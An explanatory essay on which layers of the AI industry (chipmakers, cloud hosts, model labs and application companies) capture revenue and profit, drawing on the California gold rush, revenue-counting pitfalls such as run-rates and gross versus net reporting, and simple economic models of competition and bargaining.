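# Shovel sellers and end-product makers in the AI industry: who captures the value

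## The shovel-seller analogy and the layers of the AI industry

The companies that make and sell artificial intelligence form a supply chain. Nvidia and a few other chipmakers sell processors to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which fill data centers with them and rent out the computing power. Model labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train and run AI models. Application companies pay the labs for access to the models and build products on top. The final customers are the people and businesses that buy AI to use it. Much of the trade consists of businesses selling inputs to other businesses, which raises the question of who keeps the money.

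A popular view of who profits from AI draws on the California Gold Rush, where the people who got rich were supposedly those selling shovels. In AI, a shovel seller is a firm that sells inputs to businesses making AI products, and gets paid whether or not those products succeed. An end-product maker sells an AI product to its final user. Joshi (2026) writes in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business* that chipmakers sell the "picks and shovels", cloud companies collect the first commercial returns, and OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money. By Joshi's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have put $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure since 2023 and plan another $745 billion in 2026. The consultancy BCG (2026) also names the suppliers of AI's physical infrastructure, from chip designers and memory makers to the builders of gas turbines, as the biggest winners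 so far.

### The gold rush and its records

James Marshall found gold at John Sutter's sawmill on January 24, 1848. Samuel Brannan was well placed to profit because he published a newspaper and had opened a store at Sutter's Fort the previous autumn. According to the US broadcaster PBS, he visited the diggings in early May, planned a second store, and only then stepped off the San Francisco ferry with a bottle of gold, shouting the news. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) reports that two thousand copies of a special edition of his paper had reached Missouri by the end of July. Brannan did no digging, but his store sold as much as $5,000 of goods a day, according to the Sausalito Historical Society's *California's First Millionaire* (2023), and he was reputed to be the richest man in the state before he turned to what the society calls "wild schemes".

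Levi Strauss, the other name that usually comes up, fits the story less well. According to Levi Strauss & Co. (2024), which has corrected its own legend, Strauss reached San Francisco in 1853 to open a dry goods business and did not begin selling riveted work pants until 1873, too late for the forty-niners to buy them on the way to the mines. The company's former historian, writing in True West, traces the myth to the earthquake and fire of 1906, which destroyed the firm's records. Strauss was also late to the dry goods trade. According to PBS's *Blue Jeans Empire*, the city already had 117 dry goods stores, though many were short of stock.

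Two famous merchants are weak evidence, because the other 117 are little known. *Migrating to Riches* (Clay and Jones, 2008) provides better evidence. It combines newly collected records from the 1850 and 1852 censuses with a public sample of the 1850 census to examine who went to California and how they did there. Miners gained little or nothing economically, while nonminers gained a lot.

That supports half of the saying, that digging paid badly. The evidence for the other half is weaker, because "nonminers" is a far wider group than merchants and includes clerks, carpenters and anyone else who worked for wages in town. Margo (2000), in *Wages in California during the Gold Rush*, built wage series from the hiring records of army forts and found that real wages rose very sharply at the start of the rush, then fell abruptly in 1852. In Margo's model, gold draws people out of ordinary work,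 which makes their labor scarce. A teamster who stayed behind could do very well without selling anyone a shovel, and some unknown part of the nonminers' gain presumably came from such higher wages.

California's gold miners did poorly mainly because there were so many of them. *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999) puts the average take in 1848 at $20 a day, when a skilled artisan in the East earned $1.50. The gap in living standards was smaller, because a five-cent loaf of bread cost at least fifty cents in California. By the end of that year, about 6,000 miners had obtained $10 million of gold, or some $1,700 each. Three years later, output had passed $80 million, but 100,000 miners shared it, so each got about $800. The book also cites a historian's estimate that fewer than one gold seeker in twenty went home richer.

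Local rules kept mining open to newcomers. Clay and Wright examined 52 early codes that miners wrote for their districts. All 52 limited the size of a claim, and 42 required the holder to work it. Other miners could take over an idle claim.

Competition also cut sellers' margins in other trades that rivals could enter, such as gold dust. Miners needed coins, so bankers bought their dust and shipped it to the US Mint. *Discounting gold* (Tiemann, 2021) quotes a San Francisco banker who reported in early 1850 that dust fetched around $16 an ounce, while the Mint typically returned $17.50 to $17.70. In March 1851 a group of bankers announced a common price of $17, and they soon raised it to $17.40. This reduced the gap between their price and the Mint's from about $1.50 an ounce to between 10 and 30 cents. The bankers had to cover freight and insurance out of that gap. Those costs had fallen,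 but competition led the bankers to pass the savings on to the miners.

San Francisco's speculative economy collapsed in 1854 and 1855 as gold shipments declined, according to KQED's *Boomtown History*, which quotes a June 1855 newspaper report that nearly all the city's prominent real-estate operators were bankrupt. PCGS's *The History of United States Coinage As Illustrated by the Garrett Collection* reports 77 bankruptcies in 1854 and 197 in 1855. A bank run in February 1855 brought down Adams & Co. and Page, Bacon & Co., the two firms that had regularly shipped the most gold. Clay and Jones's census data come from 1850 and 1852, so the large gains they found for nonminers predate the collapse.

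Scarcity seems to explain these outcomes better than a firm's place in the chain. Brannan had a store at the diggings when hardly anyone else did. The dust bankers were also suppliers to the miners, but their margin fell, as the miners' own earnings did, once enough competitors had arrived.

### Four assumptions behind the analogy

Carrying the saying over to AI takes some assumptions that people who repeat it rarely spell out.

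One is that the seller gets paid up front. In California, merchants kept scales on the counter to weigh the customer's gold dust, and for small purchases took a pinch of it between thumb and forefinger. AI suppliers sometimes help finance their customers' purchases instead, which gives them a stake in whether those customers succeed. Joshi reports that Google, together with the chipmaker Broadcom and several investment firms, has assembled a $200 billion financing structure to fund chips and data centers for Anthropic.

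The analogy also assumes that the seller does not depend on any one digger. With 100,000 miners, no single failure could hurt a merchant, though merchants did depend on the miners as a group. When California imposed a $20 monthly tax on foreign miners in 1850, thousands of Mexican miners left, merchants and newspaper editors protested, and the legislature repealed the tax the next year. Sellers of AI chips have far fewer customers, since four companies account for that $745 billion of planned spending.

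The analogy also assumes that suppliers don't compete with their customers. Brannan sold to miners but did not mine for gold himself. Google, however, rents computing power to model labs and competes with them by training its own Gemini models. Other AI companies also compete with the customers they supply.

Finally, the shovel seller is supposed to risk little capital. Many gold-rush storekeepers traded from tents, while mining companies made the heavy investments, paying for tunnels and quartz-crushing mills once the easy surface gold was gone. In AI the suppliers invest heavily too, and a cloud company cannot move its data center to a new market as a storekeeper could move a tent. BCG expects the AI build-out from 2026 through 2031 to be several times as large, relative to GDP, as the telecom boom around 2000.

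Whether each of these assumptions holds depends on the layer of the AI industry. A chipmaker might satisfy three of them and a cloud company one, so each needs testing at every layer, against companies' accounts and contracts.

### One payment through the layers

Suppose a lawyer pays $100 a month for a tool that drafts contracts. The amounts that follow are invented to show the mechanism, not to estimate how AI revenue splits.

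The application company that built the tool does not own a model. Each time the lawyer asks for a draft, the tool sends the request to a model lab, which bills by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. The lab's bill for the month is $40. The lab runs its model on rented chips and pays a cloud company $25 for them. This company may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave. About $15 of the $25 covers what the cloud company paid for its processors. If the chipmaker is Nvidia, it designs the processors but does not manufacture them. It passes $4 to the manufacturer, such as Taiwan's TSMC, and to the makers of the memory chips that sit beside the processors.

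| Firm | What it sells | Receives | Pays to the next firm | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | Contract-drafting tool | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Model lab | Use of a model, by the token | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Cloud company | Time on AI chips | $25 | $15 | $10 |
| Chipmaker | Processors | $15 | $4 | $11 |
| Chip factory and memory makers | Manufactured chips | $4 | – | $4 |

The last column gives each firm's value added, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. The column sums to the lawyer's $100 if we ignore electricity, buildings and the factory's own suppliers. The "Receives" column sums to $184 because it counts the same dollars again at every stage. Value added is not the same as profit, since the application company still has to pay its staff and find customers out of its $60.

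The table doesn't show the order of events. The cloud company bought its processors months or years before the lawyer subscribed, so the chipmaker was paid while the final demand was still a forecast. If the lawyer cancels, the application company loses revenue at once and the lab soon after. The cancellation affects the chipmaker only when the cloud company decides how many chips to order next.

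Real firms can also occupy more than one row, and the model labs are the clearest case. When OpenAI or Anthropic sells software developers access to its models, it is a shovel seller, and it earns from the contract tool whether or not the tool's maker ever turns a profit. When the same lab sells a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude, or to its own coding tool, it is an end-product maker and collects the whole $100 itself. It may supply a company that sells a coding assistant while also selling programmers a competing one. A lab's total revenue combines both businesses, so it can't be used to tell whether shovels or end products pay better.

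### Worth, revenue and profit

The value a product creates is different from the profit its maker earns. If the lawyer's tool saves work worth $500 a month, it creates $500 of value. The lawyer pays $100 and keeps the other $400. Value capture is the share of the total value that a firm keeps as profit, so an application company left with $10 after all its costs has captured 2%. That share depends heavily on competition. BCG expects rival retailers to pass almost all their gains from AI on to shoppers within a few years, while shareholders in banks and other financial firms, which face fewer rivals and more regulation, keep most of theirs. This is a consultancy's forecast, but competition squeezed the gold-dust bankers in the same way.

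A hypothetical small neocloud illustrates the accounting terms. It buys $200 million of chips and expects them to last five years. The purchase is capital spending, which means money spent on long-lived assets. Its accounts spread that cost over the chips' expected life as depreciation, at $40 million a year. Renting out the chips brings in revenue of $100 million a year. Power and upkeep cost $20 million a year, which together with depreciation makes a direct cost of $60 million and leaves a gross margin of 40%. Sales staff, engineers and offices cost another $25 million, leaving an operating profit of $15 million.

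The company's cash fell by $145 million in its first year, even though it reported a profit. It took in $100 million, but paid $45 million in running costs and $200 million for chips. The profit depends on a guess about how long the chips will remain useful. Changing only that guess from five years to four raises depreciation to $50 million and cuts operating profit to $5 million. At three years, the company makes an operating loss of nearly $12 million.

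The chipmaker doesn't have to make such a guess about the chips it has sold. It records the $200 million as revenue on delivery and subtracts only the cost of making and selling them. During a building boom, suppliers will therefore record their full profits before their customers record most of their costs, so comparing the two in any one year will overstate the suppliers' advantage.

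## Counting AI revenue once

The press reports Nvidia's sales, Amazon's cloud sales and Anthropic's sales as AI revenue, though much of it is the same money counted at different stages. In the earlier example, the lawyer's $100 produced $184 of receipts. To count the money once, an analyst starts with final demand, the spending of customers who use AI and do not resell it. The analyst then credits each layer with the value added by its firms. The total should equal what the final customers paid, and if it doesn't, some payment is missing or counted twice.

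Exponential View, a research firm, applied this procedure to the whole industry in June 2026. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* recounts its example, in which a customer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding assistant. Cursor's maker pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI for tokens, and the lab pays a cloud company about $30 for computing power. The three companies' receipts add up to $190. Subtracting what each company pays the next leaves $40 with the application company, $30 with the lab and $30 with the cloud company, a total of $100.

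The lawyer's cloud company spent $15 of its $25 on processors. Exponential View treats chips as capital spending and does not subtract their cost from the revenue of the cloud layer, which it calls hosting. Its method would split the lawyer's $100 into $60 for the application, $15 for the lab and $25 for hosting, which includes the $15 spent on processors.

### From one sale to an industry

The subtraction is easy, but few firms publish what they pay their suppliers. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Exponential View founder Azeem Azhar described how his team estimated the missing figures. The team assessed about a thousand companies one by one, then built financial models of the big labs and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which those companies do not report separately in any consistent way. It checked whether a company's estimated revenue was plausible given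 how many chips and gigawatts of power it had. It also compared newly leaked figures with its model. Its earlier forecasts had been too low, particularly because Anthropic did so well.

Azhar acknowledges that this is not an audit. He also has a stake in the industry as an investor in dozens of startups, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026).

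Some of the amounts that the method subtracts were never paid by one company to another. When Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centers, one part of the company supplies another, so an outsider has to guess what the computing would have cost. A higher guess assigns more of the revenue to hosting and less to models. The industry total stays the same, so it is more reliable than the split between hosting and models.

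That total was $110 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, excluding China. According to Business Engineer, hosting's share fell from 89% in the first quarter of 2024 to 82% in the first quarter of 2026, while the share of model labs rose from 8% to 11% and that of applications from 3% to 7%.

The economist DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, uses the same report but divides the revenue differently. Of the $30 billion customers paid in the first quarter of 2026, DeLong assigns $22.5 billion to data-center operators, $5 billion to labs and $2.5 billion to application companies.

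| Percent of revenue, counted once | Hosting | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cursor example | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Industry, early 2024 (Business Engineer) | 89 | 8 | 3 |
| Industry, early 2026 (Business Engineer) | 82 | 11 | 7 |
| Industry, early 2026 (DeLong) | 75 | 17 | 8 |

Bloomberg News, in its account of the report, puts the whole industry's sales in that quarter at $25 billion, not $30 billion. The most likely explanation is that the $25 billion covers only the hosting layer. Bloomberg compares that figure with $21 billion of depreciation, which it exceeds by 19%. Business Engineer gives the same 19% as the margin for hyperscalers and neoclouds alone, and a larger margin for the whole industry.

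If hosting took in $25 billion out of roughly $30 billion, its share was about 83%, close to Business Engineer's figure and well above DeLong's. Azhar gave the labs' share in that quarter as 11%, while DeLong's dollar amounts imply 17%. So 82%, 11% and 7% look like the report's own numbers. DeLong's amounts are all multiples of $2.5 billion, which suggests they are approximate, though rounding alone would not turn 11% of $30 billion into $5 billion. The disagreement is smaller than the gap between either version and the Cursor example.

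### Why hosting's share is so much larger than in one sale

A good part of the answer is that the $110 billion, as Azhar describes it, includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs pay cloud companies for training, the long computing runs that produce a model before anyone can buy it. The Cursor example includes only the computing that answers the customer's requests.

If the lab in the same $100 sale also spends $50 on training (an invented figure), the cloud company receives $80. A strict count subtracts all $80 from the lab's $60, leaving a $20 shortfall that the lab's investors have to cover. The remainders are then $40, −$20 and $80, which still sum to the customer's $100. Counting the training as a separate purchase, as Azhar's description suggests, raises the total to $150. The lab then keeps its $30, and hosting's share rises from 30% to 53%, although the customer has paid nothing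 extra.

By a rough calculation, sales like Cursor's can explain only a small part of hosting's actual share. Applications held 7% of the industry's revenue in early 2026. If they kept $40 of every $100 in sales, about 5 percentage points went to labs and another 5 to cloud companies. The labs' other 6 points must have come from selling directly, which at the example's rates brought the clouds another 6. That accounts for 11 of hosting's 82 points. The remaining 71 presumably came from training, from free users whose questions use computing power but bring in no fee, and from businesses that rent AI capacity without going through a lab. The labs' real computing bills may also be much higher than the example's.

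The $110 billion therefore mixes final demand with investors' money that the labs pay to the cloud companies. The published shares do not show how much comes from investors, which makes it harder to judge whether customers can eventually pay for the data centers.

Changes in each layer's share are easier to interpret, because the same method produced the earlier and later estimates. Azhar put the labs' share at 9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 11% a year later, while total revenue tripled. If the later quarter's total was $30 billion, the labs' revenue grew from about $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion. Hosting revenue also grew, but more slowly than revenue in the layers above it. Azhar calls this the classic maturation of a new technology, in which value begins with the hardware and moves toward applications, though he adds that nobody knows whether AI will end up where the internet did. The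 labs' gain is weak evidence of that shift, because it is only two percentage points and the model is built partly on leaks. The applications' rise from 3% to 7% is stronger evidence, although it starts from a very small base.

### What happens when chip sales join the count

In a much-quoted 2024 estimate, Apoorv Agrawal calculated that semiconductors took 83% of the revenue in generative AI and 87% of the gross profit, according to andmaverick's *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*. These percentages imply that chipmakers' gross margin was over a third higher than the average for the other layers of the industry. Agrawal is an investor at Altimeter Capital, which holds a stake in OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people judge the prospects of model labs.

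Exponential View's shares for the same year exclude chips, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But Agrawal's percentages combine chip sales, which are capital spending for the buyer, with a single year's income from services that run on chips for several years.

Suppose a cloud company buys $600 of chips that last six years, and final customers pay $150 a year for the services that run on them. In the first year the chipmaker receives $600 and the service sellers receive $150, so chips account for 80% of the combined revenue. In the second year they account for none of it. Over the six years, customers spend $900 and the chips cost $600, so the chipmaker's share of final spending is two thirds. A single-year count will exaggerate the chipmakers' share when the industry is buying chips much faster than they wear out, and would understate it if purchases fell well below the rate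 of replacement.

The pattern has not reversed in the two years since. Andmaverick's piece, as its title indicates, rejects the idea that the order of the layers is reversing. DeLong's figures allow a rough repeat of the calculation for early 2026. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter and other chip designers about $15 billion, compared with the $30 billion that users paid. Chips make up 76% of the combined amount. Agrawal's figure was 83%, but the inputs come from different sources, so the apparent fall may mean nothing.

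Spreading the equipment's cost over its life gives a fairer comparison. The quarter's depreciation charge, which covers buildings as well as chips, was $21 billion, or about 70% of the $30 billion. By this measure, equipment suppliers still have the largest claim on AI revenue, and most of what Exponential View credits to hosting goes toward the cost of past purchases.

Agrawal's method does work well for showing who received cash this year. DeLong uses the contrast this way, comparing about $100 billion of chip purchases with $30 billion of revenue. DeLong adds that nobody knows whether users are paying because the models are useful now or to prepare for better ones. The chip designers did not keep all of the $100 billion. They paid TSMC about $22 billion to manufacture the chips, and memory was an additional cost.

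### Run-rates mistaken for revenue

Alongside its $110 billion total, Exponential View published a run-rate of $175 billion, calculated by annualizing June's revenue alone. The run-rate is 1.6 times what the industry had earned over the previous year. Both figures are correct, but they were soon misreported. In *The State of the AI Economy*, Kostov shared with a forum for investment professionals a summary, credited to the newsletter The Rundown AI, that gave $110 billion as the industry's revenue for 2025 and $175 billion as its expected revenue for 2026.

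The same summary gives a quarterly growth rate of about 35%, which we can use to estimate the size of the mistake. If revenue was $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and grew at that rate before and after, the four quarters to June sum to $109 billion, which matches the published total. Calendar 2025 comes to only about $60 billion, so the summary overstated it by more than 80%. At the same growth rate, calendar 2026 would reach roughly $200 billion, and the summary's $175 billion would be too low. A run-rate overstates a growing business's past year and understates its coming year if growth continues, and both errors reverse when revenue shrinks.

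OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run-rates slightly differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, citing The Information, both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies one month of subscription revenue by 12. A customer who buys heavily for four weeks and then stops will raise the run-rate by 13 times the amount of the purchase.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts what businesses spent on deploying AI in 2026 at $177 billion, more than four times the figure for the year before. Its closeness to Exponential View's $175 billion is a coincidence. Menlo's figure covers a year of spending by businesses, while Exponential View's extrapolates from a single month and includes consumers and the labs' training. Menlo, a venture capital firm, is also an investor in Anthropic.

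Estimates of AI revenue can differ enormously just because they define it differently. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four widely cited figures for 2025, including Menlo's, and finds that the largest is 40 times the smallest. Dubach sorts the possible counts into nested categories. The narrowest covers audit-grade revenue, a wider one adds software bundles that include AI, and the widest is an umbrella category. An office suite with an AI feature shows why the categories differ so much, since the customer pays one price and someone has to decide how much of it was for AI.

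### Partner sales in full or in part

Many businesses buy a lab's models through a cloud company they already use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. On some of its partner sales, OpenAI records only the portion it keeps, which is called net reporting.

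Accounting rules allow both treatments. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is only the agent. The principal controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. OpenAI considers the net figure more accurate but doesn't always use it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counted only its 20% cut of sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, but reported its other revenue before subtracting Microsoft's 20% share.

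The choice changes a lab's apparent margin as well as how large the lab looks. Suppose the cloud company keeps $30 of the $100 as commission, and the lab spends $35 on computing to serve the customer. The table lists the commission under sales and marketing, as Anthropic does, according to The Decoder.

| One $100 partner sale | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $70 |
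| Direct cost of computing | $35 | $35 |
| Gross margin | 65% | 50% |
| Commission listed as marketing | $30 | – |
| Left for other costs and profit | $35 | $35 |

The lab has the same $35 either way, but gross reporting makes it look larger and appear to keep more of each dollar. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* warns that this inflates Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's. The problem is worse in an industry total. If the lab reports $100 and the cloud company reports its $30 commission, adding the two counts one $100 purchase as $130. If both firms report net figures, the total is correct, but the lab's figure doesn't show how much customers spend on its models.

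OpenAI's figures from the autumn of 2026 show how large the effect can be. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, after enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* likewise cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion.

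The $20 billion difference between the two totals, reported nine days apart, came from accounting rather than lost business. The $70 billion figure was reasonable to compare with Anthropic's gross revenue, but comparing it with OpenAI's own earlier net figures was misleading. If the July figure in the first report was net, some of the doubling since then came from the change in accounting. Both totals were also run-rates, so anyone who read "$70 billion" as OpenAI's revenue for the year overstated it by mistaking gross revenue for net and a run-rate for a full year's revenue.

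### Revenue mistaken for profit

Revenue always overstates a layer's profit, but by more in some layers than in others. Cloud companies kept the largest share in Exponential View's count, but after depreciation only about $4 billion of their $25 billion remained in early 2026 to cover power, staff and interest. Most of the money paid for equipment they had already bought from chipmakers and builders, so reading the 82% as a share of profit would wrongly make clouds look like by far the biggest winners.

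Agrawal's 87% is closer to a share of profit because it is based on gross profit, which subtracts the direct cost of what each layer sold. But gross profit doesn't subtract research spending, and a model lab may spend more on developing its next model than it earns in gross profit on the current one. The figure also covers a single year, when chips were scarce and buyers accepted the chipmakers' prices, so it can't show whether those prices will last once buyers have alternatives.

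## Finding which layer can hold its price

A seller can charge well above its cost only while its customers have no better option. How long that lasts depends on how many rivals the seller has, how much it costs a customer to switch, how fast the industry can add supply, and whether a firm can enter its customer's or supplier's business.

### How many rivals a layer has

Suppose a supplier makes an input at a cost of $20 a unit, and a product maker turns each unit into one finished product at no further cost. Demand for the product is P = 100 − Q, where P is its price in dollars and Q is the number sold. At $80 customers buy 20 units, and at $60 they buy 40.

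Suppose each layer has one firm. If the supplier charges w per unit, the product maker's profit is (100 − Q − w) × Q. This is zero when Q is 0 or 100 − w, and it peaks halfway between, at Q = (100 − w)/2. The supplier can work this out, so it expects a profit of (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which peaks when w is halfway between $20 and $100. It therefore charges $60, and the product maker sells 20 units at $80. The supplier earns $40 on each unit, or $800 in total, and the product maker earns $20 on each, or $400.

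If the product maker has competitors with identical products, they undercut one another until the product sells for w, the price they pay for the input, and none of them makes a profit. Buyers take 100 − w units, and the supplier's profit of (w − 20) × (100 − w) again peaks when w is $60. But 40 units sell instead of 20, so the supplier earns $1,600.

If the suppliers compete and the product maker has no competitors, the input price falls to $20. The product maker's profit is (80 − Q) × Q, which peaks at 40 units and a price of $60. This time the product maker earns the $1,600.

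| Who has rivals | Input price | Product price | Units | Supplier profit | Product maker profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither layer | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| Product makers only | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 | $800 |
| Suppliers only | $20 | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Both layers | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 | $3,200 |

Buyers gain the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. With this demand line, this gain equals half the square of the units sold.

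A monopoly supplier and a monopoly product maker together earn $1,200, which is $400 less than a single monopolist would earn, and their customers pay $20 more. The product maker adds its markup to a price that already includes the supplier's, and neither firm accounts for the sales the other loses because of its markup. Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950) was among the first papers to describe this double markup, which economists now usually call double marginalization.

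In the example, the $1,600 goes to whichever layer lacks competition, whether or not that layer sells shovels. According to Business Engineer, Exponential View reaches the same conclusion about AI, that pricing power depends on competition rather than on a layer's place in the chain.

Two competing suppliers may be enough to eliminate profit. Suppose each makes an identical input for $20 and can serve the whole market. The one that charges more sells nothing, so they undercut each other until the price falls to $20. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, argues that selling access to AI models comes unusually close to this case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer similar models and face similar costs.

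Competition lowers prices less when firms must commit to a quantity before they sell it, as chipmakers do when they book factory capacity, because each firm holds back some output to keep the price up. If product makers compete with one another, the combined earnings of equal suppliers of this kind would be $1,422 with two suppliers, $1,024 with four and $784 with six.

Exponential View measured the concentration of each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have that score.

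| Layer | Index, as Business Engineer reports it | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,775 | 2.1 |
| Applications | 2,597 | 3.9 |
| Hosting | 2,589 | 3.9 |
| Models, by tokens | 1,594 | 6.3 |

*Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from an economic consultancy, also describes AI's upstream layers as more concentrated than its downstream ones. In Exponential View's figures, that is true of chips, but hosting and applications are equally concentrated. The applications figure is also hard to use because it combines products that don't compete with each other, such as contract-drafting tools and coding assistants, so it doesn't show how many rivals each product has.

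The score for models is low partly because it counts tokens rather than money. Many tokens go through very cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. A customer who bought nine million output tokens from MiniMax and one million from Anthropic would get 90% of the tokens from MiniMax but pay 71% of the money to Anthropic.

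The model layer looks far more concentrated when measured by revenue. Evans (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate at $47 billion in the spring and OpenAI's at a little over $30 billion. Suppose all other labs, each very small, together took in another $23 billion, a figure invented to bring the total to $100 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI alone would then contribute 47² + 30², or about 3,100, to the index. This is rough because Anthropic's figure is gross and OpenAI's is net, but splitting their combined $77 billion equally would still give nearly 3,000. The model layer would move from the least concentrated to the second most concentrated, behind chips.

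Revenue shows who is being paid now, while token usage gives a better idea of where customers could go if prices rose. On OpenRouter, a service that lets users choose a model for each request, the combined token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in a year, according to Business Engineer. OpenRouter's users are more willing to shop around than most companies, so these token figures probably overstate the competition that the leading labs face today.

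### How costly it is to switch

Large customers often negotiate instead of paying a posted price. A simple formula describes the result:

price = floor + b × (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the lowest price the seller would accept, and the ceiling is the highest price the buyer would pay before turning to its next-best option. The seller's bargaining power, b, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the two monopolists agree that the supplier will provide the input at its cost of $20 plus a fixed fee. The product maker then sells 40 units at $60, leaving $1,600 for the two firms to share. If neither firm has any other business, the fee can be anywhere from zero to $1,600. With b at one half, the fee is $800.

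Then the product maker finds a poorer substitute that costs it $30 a unit, including the extra work of correcting errors. With the substitute it could sell 35 units at $65 and earn $1,225, so it will pay at most $375 for the better input. The fee falls to about $188. The supplier still has the best product and bargains as well as before, but the substitute has cut its income by more than three quarters.

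Switching costs let the supplier recover some of that. If changing suppliers means spending $400 on new software and retraining, the product maker's alternative is worth only $825, which raises the ceiling to $775 and the fee to about $388.

Switching costs seem to be low for companies that buy model use directly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe changing labs as a configuration change, and Narayanan and Kapur point to routing tools that remove most of the remaining work. *Contested Ground* says business customers also tend to buy from several providers at once, and suggests they are wary after being locked in by earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapur expect much higher switching costs for products built on models, where a customer accumulates stored documents, saved instructions and working habits.

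Narayanan and Kapur say that cloud companies escaped thin margins partly by charging customers to move data out and signing them to spending commitments, but Azhar told Excess Returns that he sees no clear lock-in at any particular hyperscaler or neocloud. Both could be right, because a company that keeps its databases with Amazon has a harder time switching than a lab that rents chips and can run its models elsewhere.

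Falling prices alone do not show that a layer has lost pricing power. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, calculates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Competition could cause such a fall by limiting what labs can charge, but so could cheaper computing, by reducing their costs. A lab whose costs fell by the same percentage would have kept the same percentage margin.

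### How fast supply can grow

A layer with many competing firms can also earn high margins if none of them can produce more. Suppose both layers in the example are competitive, but only 20 units of the input exist. Product makers bid the price up to $80. The suppliers earn $60 a unit, more than the $40 a monopolist would choose.

| Units available | Input price | Margin per unit | All suppliers' profit |
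|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $80 | $60 | $1,200 |
| 40 | $60 | $40 | $1,600 |
| 60 | $40 | $20 | $1,200 |
| 80 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

These profits exclude the cost of building the capacity. Beyond 40 units, each expansion reduces the suppliers' combined profit. A supplier may expand anyway, because it collects the whole margin on its new units while its rivals bear most of the fall in price. With 80 units available, the industry can't recover any of its building costs.

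Narayanan and Kapur expect the current shortage of AI computing to end the way earlier infrastructure booms did. They cite the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared, and American railroads, which earned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, before capacity caught up with demand and many went bankrupt.

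Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that shortages further up the supply chain will last longer. They cite an analysis in which one of TSMC's advanced production lines is the main limit on AI's growth, with AI chips' share of the line's output rising from 9% in 2025 to a projected 90% in 2027. New entrants can't quickly match the multi-year contracts that Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold with TSMC and the memory makers. Azhar told Excess Returns that the three dominant makers of the memory attached to AI chips had sold out a year in advance, but warned that memory companies tend to lose their gains when the market turns down. The two forecasts can be reconciled because Narayanan and Kapur are describing a mature industry and don't say when it will arrive.

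Suppliers of a scarce product do not always charge as much as buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC keep their prices below that level and ration their output to build a larger market for later. If the suppliers in the example charged $50 for each of their 20 units instead of $80, the product makers that received an allocation would keep the other $30 a unit, or $600 in all. Some of a cloud company's or lab's profit may therefore come from its supplier's low price, and the company or lab could lose that part if the supplier raised the price.

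### Whether a firm can enter the next layer

With one monopolist in each layer, both firms have a reason to take over the other's work. The supplier earns $800 and the product maker earns $400, but either could earn $1,600 by doing both jobs. Entering the other layer is profitable for the supplier if it costs less than $800, and for the product maker if it costs less than $1,200.

The threat of building its own supply can be enough to limit the fee a product maker pays. If it could build that supply for $500, with the same running cost of $20 a unit, it could earn $1,100 alone, so it would refuse to pay a fee of more than $500. In AI, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips, Azhar told Excess Returns. He said the labs want to own more of their computing so they can keep some of the money they now pay to others, control their own capacity, and fit chips and models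 more closely together.

A monopoly supplier whose customers compete has no such markup to recover, because it already earns the full $1,600. Riordan (2005) calls this the "single monopoly profit" theory. If the supplier moves into its customers' layer anyway, it must have another motive, such as lower costs or the chance to weaken a rival. *Contested Ground* considers whether AI companies that own several layers are seeking efficiency or control over inputs their rivals need. Labs that now compete with their own customers may simply want a markup they doubt they can keep on models.

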